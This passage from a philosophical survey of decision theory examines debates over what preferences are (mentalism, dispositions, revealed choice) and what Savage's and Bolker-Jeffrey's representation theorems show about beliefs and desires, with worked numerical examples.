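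Angner also objects more generally that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. The theory and the models built with it already fix how economists use the term, much as the rules of chess fix what a bishop is without a definition independent of the game. Angner accepts that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory, but not that Hausman has discovered what preferences are.

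Hausman replies that Angner has misread him, though he admits that some of his wording encouraged this. He says he never meant that economists should model an exhaustive weighing of considerations, since people don't weigh them exhaustively and there could be no theory of how they do. He accepts what Angner says about the post-war economists but thinks that they misunderstood their own practice, which requires preferences to be subjective states. He uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice, so he sees nothing for Angner to reject in the definition of preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations".

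This answers the charge that Hausman's account makes impossible demands on people's minds, but it also weakens the account. In 2012 Hausman described preferences as "more cognitive, more like judgments" than desires are, but a habit or a gut reaction can also produce a ranking that influences choice, and neither is much like a judgement. On this weaker reading, Hausman can no longer use Broome's argument to defend the axiom of transitivity, because that argument applies only to judgements about what is better.

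Angner is probably right that economists can estimate the demand for coffee without a definition of preference. The axioms alone would not fix the meaning of the word, because many relations are complete and transitive, including "at least as tall as". Economists' use of preferences to explain choices narrows the meaning, but Hausman relies on this same practice to support his definition. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether it helps to state what the practice assumes. Hausman thinks it does, because economists who are clear about these assumptions will see that they have to say something about how preferences among actions form. Angner's position gives economists a reason not to ask what makes it true that the woman prefers tea, but it does not answer the question.

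### Are preferences like electrons?

Hausman's account of human preferences is a form of mentalism, the view that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices and cannot be reduced to them. Much of the view's appeal comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 idea that decision theory systematically works out what follows from some "well-chosen platitudes" about what people believe, want and choose. People ordinarily explain an action by citing a belief and a desire. For example, a man leaves his office for a café because he wants a cappuccino and believes he can get one there. The belief and the desire are supposed to be both the causes of his action and his reasons for it. In decision theory, probabilities take the place of beliefs, and preferences or utilities take the place of desires.

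In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that these states are as real as the unobserved objects of other sciences. Physicists infer electrons from the trails that particles leave in a cloud chamber, and archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence of how people lived. So even if choices were economists' only evidence, their theories could still be about something other than choices.

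1. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers should provisionally accept that the things their best theories are committed to are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

A theory is committed to whatever is present in all of its admissible models, where a model is one way the world could be if the theory were true. Every admissible model of standard choice theory contains something that ranks the agent's options. Dietrich and List count this as a sign of a mental state because its role is to motivate the agent's actions. They allow that the theory may simplify the state considerably, as a geologist's model simplifies a volcano.

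Dietrich and List use a variant of Sen's dinner guest to show that it matters in practice what preferences are. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. He may have complicated preferences about which apple to take from which selection, or he may like large apples best and follow a rule of politeness. Both hypotheses fit his choices. Dietrich and List think there is still a fact about which is correct, because the reasons the guest would give if asked depend on which is true, and the hypotheses may predict different choices in new situations. They concede that the question is mostly metaphysical when an agent chooses with perfect consistency and without risk, because the choices then determine a unique ranking.

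Moscati objects to Dietrich and List's first premise. Some respectable theories of decision-making describe people as following simple rules and contain no preferences. If these are also among the best theories, the argument does not settle whether people have preferences, rules or both. He also complains that Dietrich and List make every theoretical construct real by fiat. That seems too harsh, since they accept these constructs only provisionally and would give them up if the theory failed. But their example of the dinner guest does reveal a gap in the argument. A ranking of apples paired with the selections they come from would fit the guest's choices even if he acted out of politeness. So when a successful theory contains a ranking, that is weak evidence that the agent has that particular ranking in mind.

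Hausman accepts that preferences are real but rejects the comparison with electrons. He counts beliefs and preferences as part of commonsense reality, like tables and chairs, because they play almost exactly the same role in economics as beliefs and desires play in everyday explanation.

### One disposition, many causes

In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, Guala (2019) proposes a third option, that preferences are dispositions to choose. A thing has a disposition when its causal properties make it behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and people can know this without knowing the chemistry. In Guala's account, the circumstances that trigger preferences include the agent's beliefs, so preferences cannot be mere patterns of behaviour. They need not be mental either, because different mechanisms can produce the same disposition.

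This can happen even within one person. Suppose Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he felt a surge of disgust, the second time he remembered being ill and decided against it, and by the third time he was avoiding it out of habit. In all three cases he preferred not to eat pepperoni pizza.

Guala's main example compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. The buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price, and each of the committee's three members ranks three candidates. The table lists each ranking from best to worst.

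| The buyer's cars | The committee's candidates |
|---|---|
| Comfort: X, Y, Z | First member: Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed: Z, X, Y | Second member: Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price: Y, Z, X | Third member: Jones, Brown, Smith |

The buyer saves effort by comparing two cars at a time and choosing the one that is better in more respects. As a result, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The committee has to vote on two candidates at a time, and it prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith, each by two votes to one. The cycles are identical, but psychology explains only the buyer's. Showing her the cars differently might break her cycle. The university would have to change its voting rules to break the committee's, because every member already has a transitive ranking.

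Guala points out that scientists also apply choice theory to animals. When laboratory mice have to work for different kinds of water, their behaviour fits a demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by the role they play, could reply that committees and crabs have mental states too. Guala answers that this would be useful to scientists only if a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, which he thinks unlikely.

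Hausman accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, and that his own account therefore applies only to human beings. But he counts a person's disposition to choose tea as a mental state, and Guala agrees that the causes of human preferences are mainly psychological. They therefore disagree about how general the concept of preference should be, but they hardly disagree about human cases like the woman in the café.

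### Thoma's argument from finely described options

Mentalists claim that their view, unlike revealed preference, lets decision theory explain actions in the way Lewis described. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues from four premises that it does not.

1. Everyday explanations cite attitudes to broadly described things, such as a liking for coffee.
2. Decision theory needs preferences among finely described options.
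3. People often have no attitudes to options described so finely, even when they act for reasons.
4. When they do have such attitudes, citing one of them explains very little.

She concludes that mentalism does not provide the explanations that motivated it, and that it prevents economists from applying the theory to many ordinary choices. Economists should therefore treat the preferences in their models as choices, and infer people's broader desires from them.

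Thoma supports the first two premises with the case of the coffee drinker who has tea before an important meeting. In her version, she is the drinker, and has coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for the meeting. If he models both choices as between "coffee" and "tea", she can be consistent only if she is indifferent between them. But she is not indifferent, because each morning she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it and she had to look for it. He therefore has to include the meeting in his description of the options. To cover other mornings, he may also need to include whether the milk is running low, whether she is late, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

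For the third premise, Thoma describes a tired woman who makes coffee while thinking only of coffee. She has never compared coffee and tea on a morning with no meeting, plenty of milk and time to spare. She still acts intentionally and for a reason, which is that she likes the taste. She foresees that making coffee means she will leave the house five minutes later, but she does not intend this. Her choice can also be rational, because she can do what serves her desires best on balance without forming an attitude to the option as a whole. Some psychological models describe how this could happen. In decision field theory, a person's attention shifts at random from one feature of an option to another, and she decides when her accumulated evaluations pass a threshold, which may happen before she has considered every relevant feature.

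The fourth premise is that a finely described preference would explain almost nothing, even if someone had one. If a child swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another and tells an adult she did it "because I preferred it", she has explained very little. Listing every feature of the card and the occasion would not help, because the adult still would not know which features attracted her and which she merely put up with. He might work this out from the pattern of her preferences, but he could do so equally well from the pattern of her choices. Thoma adds that preference and choice differ only when someone acts against their preference, and in that case the preference does not explain what they did.

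Hausman answers that Thoma is "making too much of an idealization", because economists need to describe options only as finely as a particular question requires. To explain Thoma's two mornings, they need only distinguish drinking coffee or tea when staying calm matters from drinking them when it does not. He adds that people's choices are no more finely described than their attitudes. Thoma simply drank coffee on one day and tea on the next. An economist who had observed her for weeks might still be surprised when a sore throat led her to drink tea on a day without stress.

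The point about choices is a good reply to Thoma's proposed alternative. She needs facts about what people would choose in many finely described circumstances, and observed behaviour does not supply them. The appeal to idealization is less successful against her third premise. She requires only that options include whatever might affect the choices the economist wants to cover, not that they be complete states of the world. Even a modest model of breakfast drinks includes combinations of circumstances that the tired woman has never considered. Hausman can say that the model is approximately true of her, but he still has to say which facts about her it approximates.

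His best answer is probably that the preference is a disposition. Most people believe that teapots are smaller than elephants, although they have never thought about it. In the same sense, the tired woman may prefer coffee on a morning with no meeting, since remembering a meeting would have stopped her from making it. Thoma considers a similar reply, on which the woman weighs the considerations unconsciously. She objects that this weighing could produce the choice directly, so we gain nothing by adding an attitude between the weighing and the choice. Her objection seems fair for the breakfast case, but it is less convincing for a voter who cares which candidate wins. The voter cannot choose between the two results, so her weighing has to produce something other than a choice between them. Beck thinks that Thoma also relies on problematic assumptions about functionalism, because she takes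 everyday psychology to fix the role a state must play to count as a preference. A functionalist could let decision theory fix that role instead.

These replies do not refute Thoma's point about explanation, and Hausman nearly accepts it. He says that treating preferences as total evaluations suits many of economists' purposes but is "a very poor choice" for understanding how people deliberate. If someone asks why Thoma drank tea on the second morning, the informative answer mentions the meeting. Her total ranking shows only that staying calm outweighed the taste of coffee. Lewis's platitudes are about the considerations that go into such a ranking, so decision theory does less to systematize everyday explanation than Lewis suggested.

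A total ranking also does little to help someone who is still deciding, because she has yet to work out how the considerations balance. This bears on whether one reading of decision theory can serve both explanation and advice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that it cannot. He thinks theorists do better to treat utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real when describing people, but need the view that both merely represent an agent's preferences in order to say how people ought to choose. Hausman's account is compatible with that second view too, since the preferences could be evaluations even if the numbers only represent them.

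## What representation theorems show about an agent

Hausman and Thoma disagree about what lies behind a preference, but many decision theorists start with preferences and use them to explain an agent's beliefs and desires. Representation theorems show that numbers can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms, and perhaps an agent's beliefs and desires are nothing more than those numbers. If everyone ought to obey the axioms, perhaps it follows that everyone ought to maximize expected utility.

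Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can fulfil only part of this hope, because it takes the probabilities in lotteries as given. Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities too, so philosophers have expected the most from it.

### Savage's theorem

Savage distinguished states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, and exactly one state is actual. A consequence is something that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk.

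| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered | dry but encumbered |
| Leave it at home | wet | dry and unencumbered |

Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.6, and her utilities are 0 for being wet, 5 for being dry but encumbered, and 10 for being dry and unencumbered. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Savage wanted to recover all these numbers from her preferences among acts. He assumed seven axioms, stated roughly below, in which an event is a set of states.

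1. Her preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, her ranking of them depends only on what they lead to when it does occur.
3. Replacing a consequence with a better one, on any event she does not rule out, improves the act.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. She prefers some consequence to some other.
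6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing what either act leads to on just one of them would not alter her preference.
7. If she prefers an act to every consequence that a second act might have, she ranks the first at least as high as the second.

Savage proved that if an agent obeys all seven of his postulates, there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function u that is unique up to unit and zero point, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. When an act f has finitely many possible consequences, its expected utility is the sum of p(E)u(f(E)) over the events E on which f has its different consequences.

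Savage derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences between bets. If she would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if a coin lands heads, then by his definition she thinks rain more likely than heads. We can measure her probability for rain more precisely by using ten tosses of the coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose she is indifferent between betting on any one sequence and betting on any other. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006. The sixth axiom ensures that such comparisons can be as fine as we like. Once we have her probabilities, we can find her utilities by the method used earlier for tea, coffee and milk.

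### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems like Savage's neither explain what beliefs and desires are nor justify maximizing expected utility. They first point out that something can behave as if a description were true of it even when the description is false, as a cash machine behaves like a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

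They then imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but does not change his preferences. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her. Yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe, and acts on it. Since his preferences have not changed, Savage's method yields the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

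It would be peculiar for Holmes to desire to endanger Adler but never be inclined to do anything about it. Ruling this out, though, requires assuming a connection between preference, belief and desire that the mathematics does not establish. Meacham and Weisberg think this assumption is unsupported if it is a factual claim about people and uninteresting if it is a stipulation.

The strongest of the three versions of the factual claim is that people obey the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their beliefs and desires. But people often violate the axioms, both in experiments and in ordinary life. Many would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get a special satisfaction from a large percentage discount. If we count every bias and impulse as part of what people want, though, utility is just whatever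 remains of preference after we subtract belief.

A weaker version is that the numbers approximately describe our beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that other theories at the same level of abstraction predict people's choices better. One is cumulative prospect theory, on which people value gains and losses relative to a starting point and give too much weight to small chances. The weakest version is that the numbers would describe our beliefs and desires if we obeyed the axioms. No evidence supports or contradicts this version, because nobody has studied people who obey them. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if we were perfect utilitarians we would have no bodily desires.

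The alternative is to define "belief" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem yields. Then people who violate the axioms have no beliefs or utilities in this sense, which makes the terms useless for describing them. People who obey the axioms maximize expected utility by definition, so telling them to do so is pointless.

This dilemma works against anyone who expects mathematics alone to reveal what is in a person's mind, but it may not cover every assumption one might make. Functionalists think that tending to produce certain choices is part of what a desire is, and this claim is neither an experimental finding nor an arbitrary definition. Meacham and Weisberg's best answer, which they take from David Christensen, is that beliefs and desires have other effects too. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room to avoid one. Belief also responds to perception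 and memory, and gives rise to anger and fear, so there is little reason to let its connection with preference alone determine what someone believes. Holmes might shudder with pleasure at the thought of Adler in danger while still preferring to save her. So the functionalist can probably say that Holmes's case is abnormal, but not that preferences alone determine beliefs.

### Does the theorem justify maximizing?

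The second use of the theorem has the same gap. Suppose Jones has a glass of old whisky in front of him, and drinking it has the highest expected utility given his actual beliefs and desires, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences might still obey the axioms, because they could be exactly those of a puritan who maximizes expected utility. If rationality requires only orderly preferences, Jones has done nothing irrational. To call him irrational, we have to assume that the numbers that fit a person's preferences represent his real beliefs and desires, and this assumption faces the same dilemma as before.

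A weaker conclusion is that people should choose *as if* they were maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg say that this abandons the argument's aim, since it means only that people's preferences should obey the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start. That seems too dismissive. A person can accept each axiom without seeing what they jointly commit her to, and she can use the theorem to work out how to rank gambles she has never considered.

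But this advice only requires her preferences to be consistent. If she has not yet decided between two options, either choice will maximize expected utility on some assignment of probabilities and utilities. This limits Okasha's suggestion that advice about choice needs only utilities that represent preferences. Jones could follow such advice as a consistent puritan or a consistent drinker, so it would not help him see that he is missing a whisky he wants.

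### Nine times p, plus one

Even when an agent's beliefs and preferences are in perfect harmony, it is not obvious that her beliefs are probabilities. Lyle Zynda showed why in 2000. Take an agent who maximizes expected utility with probabilities p and utilities u, and replace each p with b = 9p + 1. An event she is certain of now gets 10 and an impossible event gets 1. Then change the rule for valuing an act. Multiply each b by the utility of the act's consequence on that event, add up the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities. In symbols, the value of the act is

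Σ b·u − Σ u = Σ (9p + 1)u − Σ u = 9 Σ p·u.

This is nine times the act's expected utility, so the agent ranks all acts as before. But b is not a probability function. The probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to the probability of a certain event. In the umbrella case, b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain, which add up to 11, but b is 10 for a certain event.

Other transformations also work. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes five, and the table below applies three of them, including Zynda's, to the walker with the umbrella.

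| "Belief" used | Rain | No rain | Value of taking umbrella | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9p + 1 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 45 | 36 |
| 10 to the power p | 3.98 | 2.51 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| a different probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the third row, the rule is to raise each "belief" to the power of the utility and multiply the results. In the last row, the walker thinks rain and no rain equally likely but cares more about what happens to her when it rains. For her, being dry but encumbered has a utility of 6 in the rain and 4 otherwise, and being dry and unencumbered on a rainless day has a utility of 8. Savage's proof that only one probability function fits her preferences assumes the expected utility rule and utilities that are the same in every state. The second and third rows don't use the expected utility rule, and the utilities in the last row vary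 with the state.

Christensen accepts that the theorem cannot show what an agent's beliefs are. He tries to repair the argument by adding the norm that anyone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize if B occurs to the same prize if A occurs. Savage had treated this preference as the definition of being more confident. For Christensen, someone's beliefs can differ from those we would infer from their bets, as Holmes's do after the blow, but then the person is irrational. If only one set of beliefs obeyed the norm, and it consisted of probabilities, rational beliefs would have to be probabilities. But in Zynda's example, b is nine times p plus one, so it ranks events in the same order as p and obeys the norm whenever p does. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorem shows p to be unique only among probability functions.

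Perhaps, though, p and b are the same beliefs on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are the same temperatures. Zynda took roughly this view. He concluded that only what all the fitting representations share is real, which he thought was the agent's ranking of events by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg object that the sizes of the gaps in confidence matter too. Nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 being 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but deciding whether Bush or Dick Cheney is more likely to be an alien might take a moment. The natural explanation is that the first gap is much larger. On Zynda's view, we also can't say that one person is more confident of something than another is.

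Alan Hájek objects to the suggestion that the choice between p and b is a convention. He says b breaks the rules of probability, so an agent with those beliefs does not have probabilistic beliefs. Elliott thinks this objection is relevant only if beliefs have just one correct numerical description, and compares the case with length. When we measure in metres, we add the lengths of two rods to find their length end to end. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, and multiply. Rods of one and two metres would then get 10 and 100, and the joined rod would get 10 × 100 = 1,000, but the rods themselves would be the same.

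Elliott proposes that two representations describe the same psychology if we can convert the beliefs and the utilities separately, number by number, and the preferences always stay the same. The second and third rows of the table pass this test. The last row fails because a utility of 5 would have to become 6 in the rain and 4 otherwise, which no conversion of utilities alone can do.

This seems to be the right response to Zynda's example, which is less alarming than it first looks. But the last row is still a problem. It describes a different walker, who thinks rain less likely and minds rainy days more, and no preference among Savage's acts distinguishes her from the first. Elliott can say there is a fact about which walker we have because he thinks beliefs are real states that help cause preferences, but someone who hoped to construct beliefs from preferences cannot say this.

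### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's method requires a very large set of preferences, because the agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, including those that correspond to nothing she could do. The umbrella case has two states and three consequences, so there are nine such functions, and only two of them correspond to something the walker can do. One of the others would leave her dry and unencumbered if it rains but wet if it does not, and another would leave her dry and unencumbered whatever the weather.

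A constant act has the same consequence in every state. Savage needs one for each consequence because he counts one consequence as better than another when the agent prefers the constant act that yields the first to the one that yields the second. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give the example of a traveller who goes to the airport and finds that the flight is cancelled. Arriving by plane at a certain time is a possible consequence if the flight leaves, but Savage's agent must also consider arriving by that plane when it never took off. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act in which the agent flips a coin to control whether there is a nuclear attack. She has to rank this act even if she is sure she could not perform it.

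*Great Expectations. Part I* explains that Savage thought the demand reasonable because one can ask an agent about any pair of functions, but it also calls the assumption rather strong. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends it further by arguing that we can always add hypothetical acts to an agent's options without changing how she ranks the original ones. That is true, but there is usually more than one way to add them. If all we know about the woman in the café is that she ranks tea over coffee over milk, we can extend her preferences to lotteries so that coffee gets a utility of 0.7, 0.2, or any other number between 0 and 1. Her actual preferences do not favour any of these extensions, so the extended ranking reflects the theorist's choice as much as her preferences.

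Gaifman and Liu try to manage with fewer acts. Their earlier *Context-dependent Utilities* calls the transfer of a consequence from one state to another "miraculous" in many cases, including simple ones that Savage offered as natural applications. They prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent does not rank them equally and we only want utilities for acts with finitely many consequences. Two are enough because we can measure the value of other consequences against them. Suppose the constant acts are winning $100 and winning nothing, both of which are possible whether or not the flight leaves. To measure the value of arriving by plane, we can look only at the states in which the flight leaves, and ask what chance of $100 the traveller would find equally good there. She never has to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight. Gaifman and Liu also remove Savage's assumption that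 the agent can consider infinite combinations of events, which he disliked but could not avoid.

The theorem no longer covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences, but Gaifman and Liu argue that a theory of human decisions does not need those. Their version is a clear improvement, although some unrealistic acts remain. Like Savage, they let an agent combine parts of two acts into a new one. For example, combining "take the umbrella" with "leave it at home" gives an act that leaves the walker dry but encumbered if it rains, and dry and unencumbered if it does not. Each consequence is possible in its own state, but the walker would have to know the weather in advance to perform the act. The agent must also still have infinitely many preferences, because the sixth axiom requires events to be divisible without limit.

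### Wedgwood's three kinds of preference

Ralph Wedgwood thinks that this last requirement is enough to rule out measuring preferences by a theorem. He assumes that a preference is a mental state in which somebody represents two prospects, and that each representation uses some cognitive resources. Human beings have limited resources, so they cannot have infinitely many preferences, and rationality cannot require what is impossible for them. Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent's preferences need only be *extendible* to a complete and coherent set. Since there may be many extensions, her preferences correspond to a family of utility functions, and she prefers A to B only if every function in the family gives A the higher number.

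Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that even this fallback position fails on the view he calls neo-Humean, which holds that rational choices maximize expected utility and that utility measures only the agent's subjective preferences. He considers what preferences could be if they are real mental states that people ordinarily recognize.

Preferences might be likings, but likings are partial and often conflict without irrationality. Someone may be drawn to reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover because it would be illuminating, and put off because it is long and wordy. If she likes reading it more than the alternative in one way and less in another, her likings do not rank the two.

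Preferences might be choices. Wedgwood borrows John Broome's example of someone deciding between a career in the army and one in the church, who thinks neither is better but does not think they are equally good. Offered only these two, she treats both as eligible. If she is also offered the same army career with $500 more in salary, she rules out the original army career, because the higher-salary version is plainly better, but the church stays eligible. If preferring one option to another means treating only the first as eligible, she prefers the church to the original army career only when the higher-salary version is also available. No utility function or family of utility functions can give both results.

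A defender of preference as choice has a fairly good answer to this. Economists usually define preference by what someone would choose from a pair, so the extra option is irrelevant. On that definition, she has no preference between the church and either army career, but she prefers the better-paid army career to the other. A family of utility functions can easily represent these preferences. Some of the functions rank the church highest and others the better-paid army career, but none ranks the original army career highest, which is why she rules it out. Wedgwood's example therefore counts against a definition of preference that many of his opponents do not use.

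Finally, preferences might be judgements that one thing is better than another. But someone can think it 60 per cent likely that A is slightly better than B and 40 per cent likely that B is vastly better than A. She believes that A is probably better, yet she would sensibly choose B. To derive her choice from her judgements, we have to weight each option's possible degrees of goodness by their probabilities and compare the averages. Preferences defined by this comparison do satisfy the axioms, but then expected goodness guides her choices, and preference and utility are redundant. Wedgwood concludes that neo-Humeans should give up their view for a neo-Aristotelian one, on which rational choices maximize the expectation of a certain kind of value.

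Wedgwood puts Hausman's total evaluations in this last group, because he cannot see how they differ from value judgements. Hausman would now deny this, since he counts any ranking that influences choice as an evaluation, however it arose. Wedgwood also excludes mere dispositions, because he thinks rationality demands less of them than of actual attitudes. A neo-Humean could still hold that preferences are dispositional rankings and defend the axioms in some other way, such as by money-pump arguments. Wedgwood's own account requires goodness to come in measurable degrees, and he still has to explain what makes one number for goodness correct and another incorrect. Representation theorems were attractive because they seemed to answer that question for utility.

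### Theorems run both ways

Decision theorists who start from preference often write as though deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences showed that preferences explain them. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, attributes the orthodox view, on which preference is fundamental, to both Savage and Richard Jeffrey, and develops an alternative that starts elsewhere. The mathematics allows this. If we start with the walker's probabilities and utilities and let her rank acts by expected utility, her preferences are transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers. They also satisfy Savage's second axiom, because whatever two acts have in common contributes equally to both sums. Her probabilities and utilities can also be recovered from her preferences, given extra assumptions about how many acts she ranks.

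Other theorems lead from comparisons of likelihood to numerical probabilities. With suitable assumptions, one can go from preferences to comparisons of likelihood, to probabilities, to expected utilities, and back to preferences. Explanations can't be circular in this way, so being able to derive one of these from another doesn't show which is more basic. Similarly, we can calculate the side of a square from its area, or its area from its side, and neither calculation shows which is more basic. Savage's proof is therefore acceptable both to people who think that beliefs and desires produce preferences and to people who think that beliefs and desires summarize preferences. The first group will say that the walker takes her umbrella because she thinks it will probably rain. The second will say that her thinking so consists in her readiness to take it, along with the bets she would accept.

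## Valuing propositions instead of whole worlds: the Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Savage's agent has to rank acts that nobody could perform, because Savage lets any consequence follow from any state. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this by having agents rank propositions, such as "it rains", "I take the umbrella", and "I take the umbrella and it stays dry". The mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms for such rankings and proved a representation theorem, which he explained to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

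We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a world is a complete way things might be. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) says that an agent prefers X to Y if, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. States, consequences and acts are all propositions, and an act is one that the agent can make true at will. Bradley points out that rain is a state of the world to a farmer but a consequence to a shaman who dances for it.

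### The desirability of a swim

One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of the swim depends on what might come of it. The swimmer could get cramp, and then she could drown. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition's value reflects uncertainty of this kind. Let P(A) be the agent's probability for A, and let d(A) be its desirability, which measures how good she would take the news to be that A is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

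d(A or B) = [P(A)d(A) + P(B)d(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose she gives a probability of 0.18 to swimming without cramp, which has a desirability of 10, and 0.02 to swimming with cramp, which has a desirability of −20. The desirability of swimming is then (0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20)) / 0.2 = 7. The −20 comes from the same formula. She gives 0.002 to getting cramp and drowning, which has a desirability of −200, and 0.018 to getting cramp and surviving, which has a desirability of 0, so the desirability of swimming with cramp is (0.002 × (−200) + 0.018 × 0) / 0.02 = −20.

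She could instead have divided the swim into cold-water and warm-water swimming, and the answer would still have been 7. Joyce thinks every decision theory needs to give the same answer however the possibilities are divided, because people never describe outcomes finely enough to settle everything they care about. Savage's formula is reliable only when outcomes are described that finely. Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. Money may be worth more to her when she is ill, and being insured may make her careless about her health. To use Savage's theory, she would have to redescribe the problem until neither was true. With Jeffrey's, she can use the desirability of being insured and ill, and the probability of falling ill given that she is insured.

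The usual zero point for desirability is a tautology, such as "I swim or I don't", because learning it is no news. It follows that P(A)d(A) + P(not-A)d(not-A) = 0. So, for given probabilities, the better it would be to learn that A is true, the worse it would be to learn that A is false. Here, not swimming has a desirability of −1.4/0.8 = −1.75.

### Bolker's axioms

Bolker derives these numbers from a ranking of propositions that is complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. He adds two axioms.

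- **Averaging:** if A and B are incompatible, then A ≻ B implies A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and A ~ B implies A ~ (A or B) ~ B. Someone who prefers visiting one museum to visiting another should rank "I visit one or the other" between them.
- **Impartiality:** suppose that A, B and C are incompatible with one another, A ~ B, C is not ranked equally with them, and (A or C) ~ (B or C). Then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that is incompatible with A and B.

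Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but requires much less. Their theory allows lotteries that give any probabilities to getting tea or milk. In Jeffrey's theory, as Broome explains, propositions keep the probabilities the agent already gives them, so she never has to imagine a coin toss deciding tomorrow's weather.

Impartiality is easiest to understand as a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. Suppose that A and B both have a desirability of 10, and C has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.2. If A has a probability of 0.1, then "A or C" has a desirability of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If B has a probability of 0.3, then "B or C" has a desirability of 3/0.5, or 6. "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable only if A and B are equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whichever third proposition we use.

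Bolker also assumes that the propositions form a complete and atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra contains the negation of each of its members and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. It is complete, in a different sense from a complete ranking, if it also contains the disjunction of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. It is atomless if every proposition except the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones. For example, the propositions could be regions of the line from 0 to 1, where we ignore any differences between regions that have no length. Every region with some length can be cut in two, and a single point counts as the contradiction because it has no length.

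A complete possible world would be like a single point, so the algebra does not contain one. It doesn't need one, because the formula gives the desirability of a swim in terms of more specific propositions, theirs in terms of still more specific ones, and so on without end. Demski relies on this when he denies that a rational agent needs a utility function over complete physical states. Because there is no most specific proposition, every proposition's value depends on the agent's beliefs. Bradley finds this plausible. He doubts that people have preferences that no new information could change, since even health and wealth would be unwelcome if they aroused murderous envy.

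### A farmer who cares only about rain

Bolker proved that if a ranking obeys his axioms, there are a probability function P and a desirability function d that satisfy the formula above, and the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when d(A) ≥ d(B). But they are not the only such pair. With the tautology at zero, P′ and d′ represent the same ranking if and only if

P′ = P(cd + 1) and d′ = ad/(cd + 1),

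for some number a above zero and some c that makes cd + 1 positive for every proposition.

Suppose a farmer cares only about whether it rains. Rain has a desirability of 1 for her, and no rain has a desirability of −1. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. She has a barometer, and if its reading falls, she will think rain is 80 per cent likely. If it does not fall, she will think rain is 20 per cent likely. The table shows the results for a = 1 and c = 0.5, which is allowed because every desirability is above −2.

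| Proposition | P | d | P′ | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The barometer falls | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
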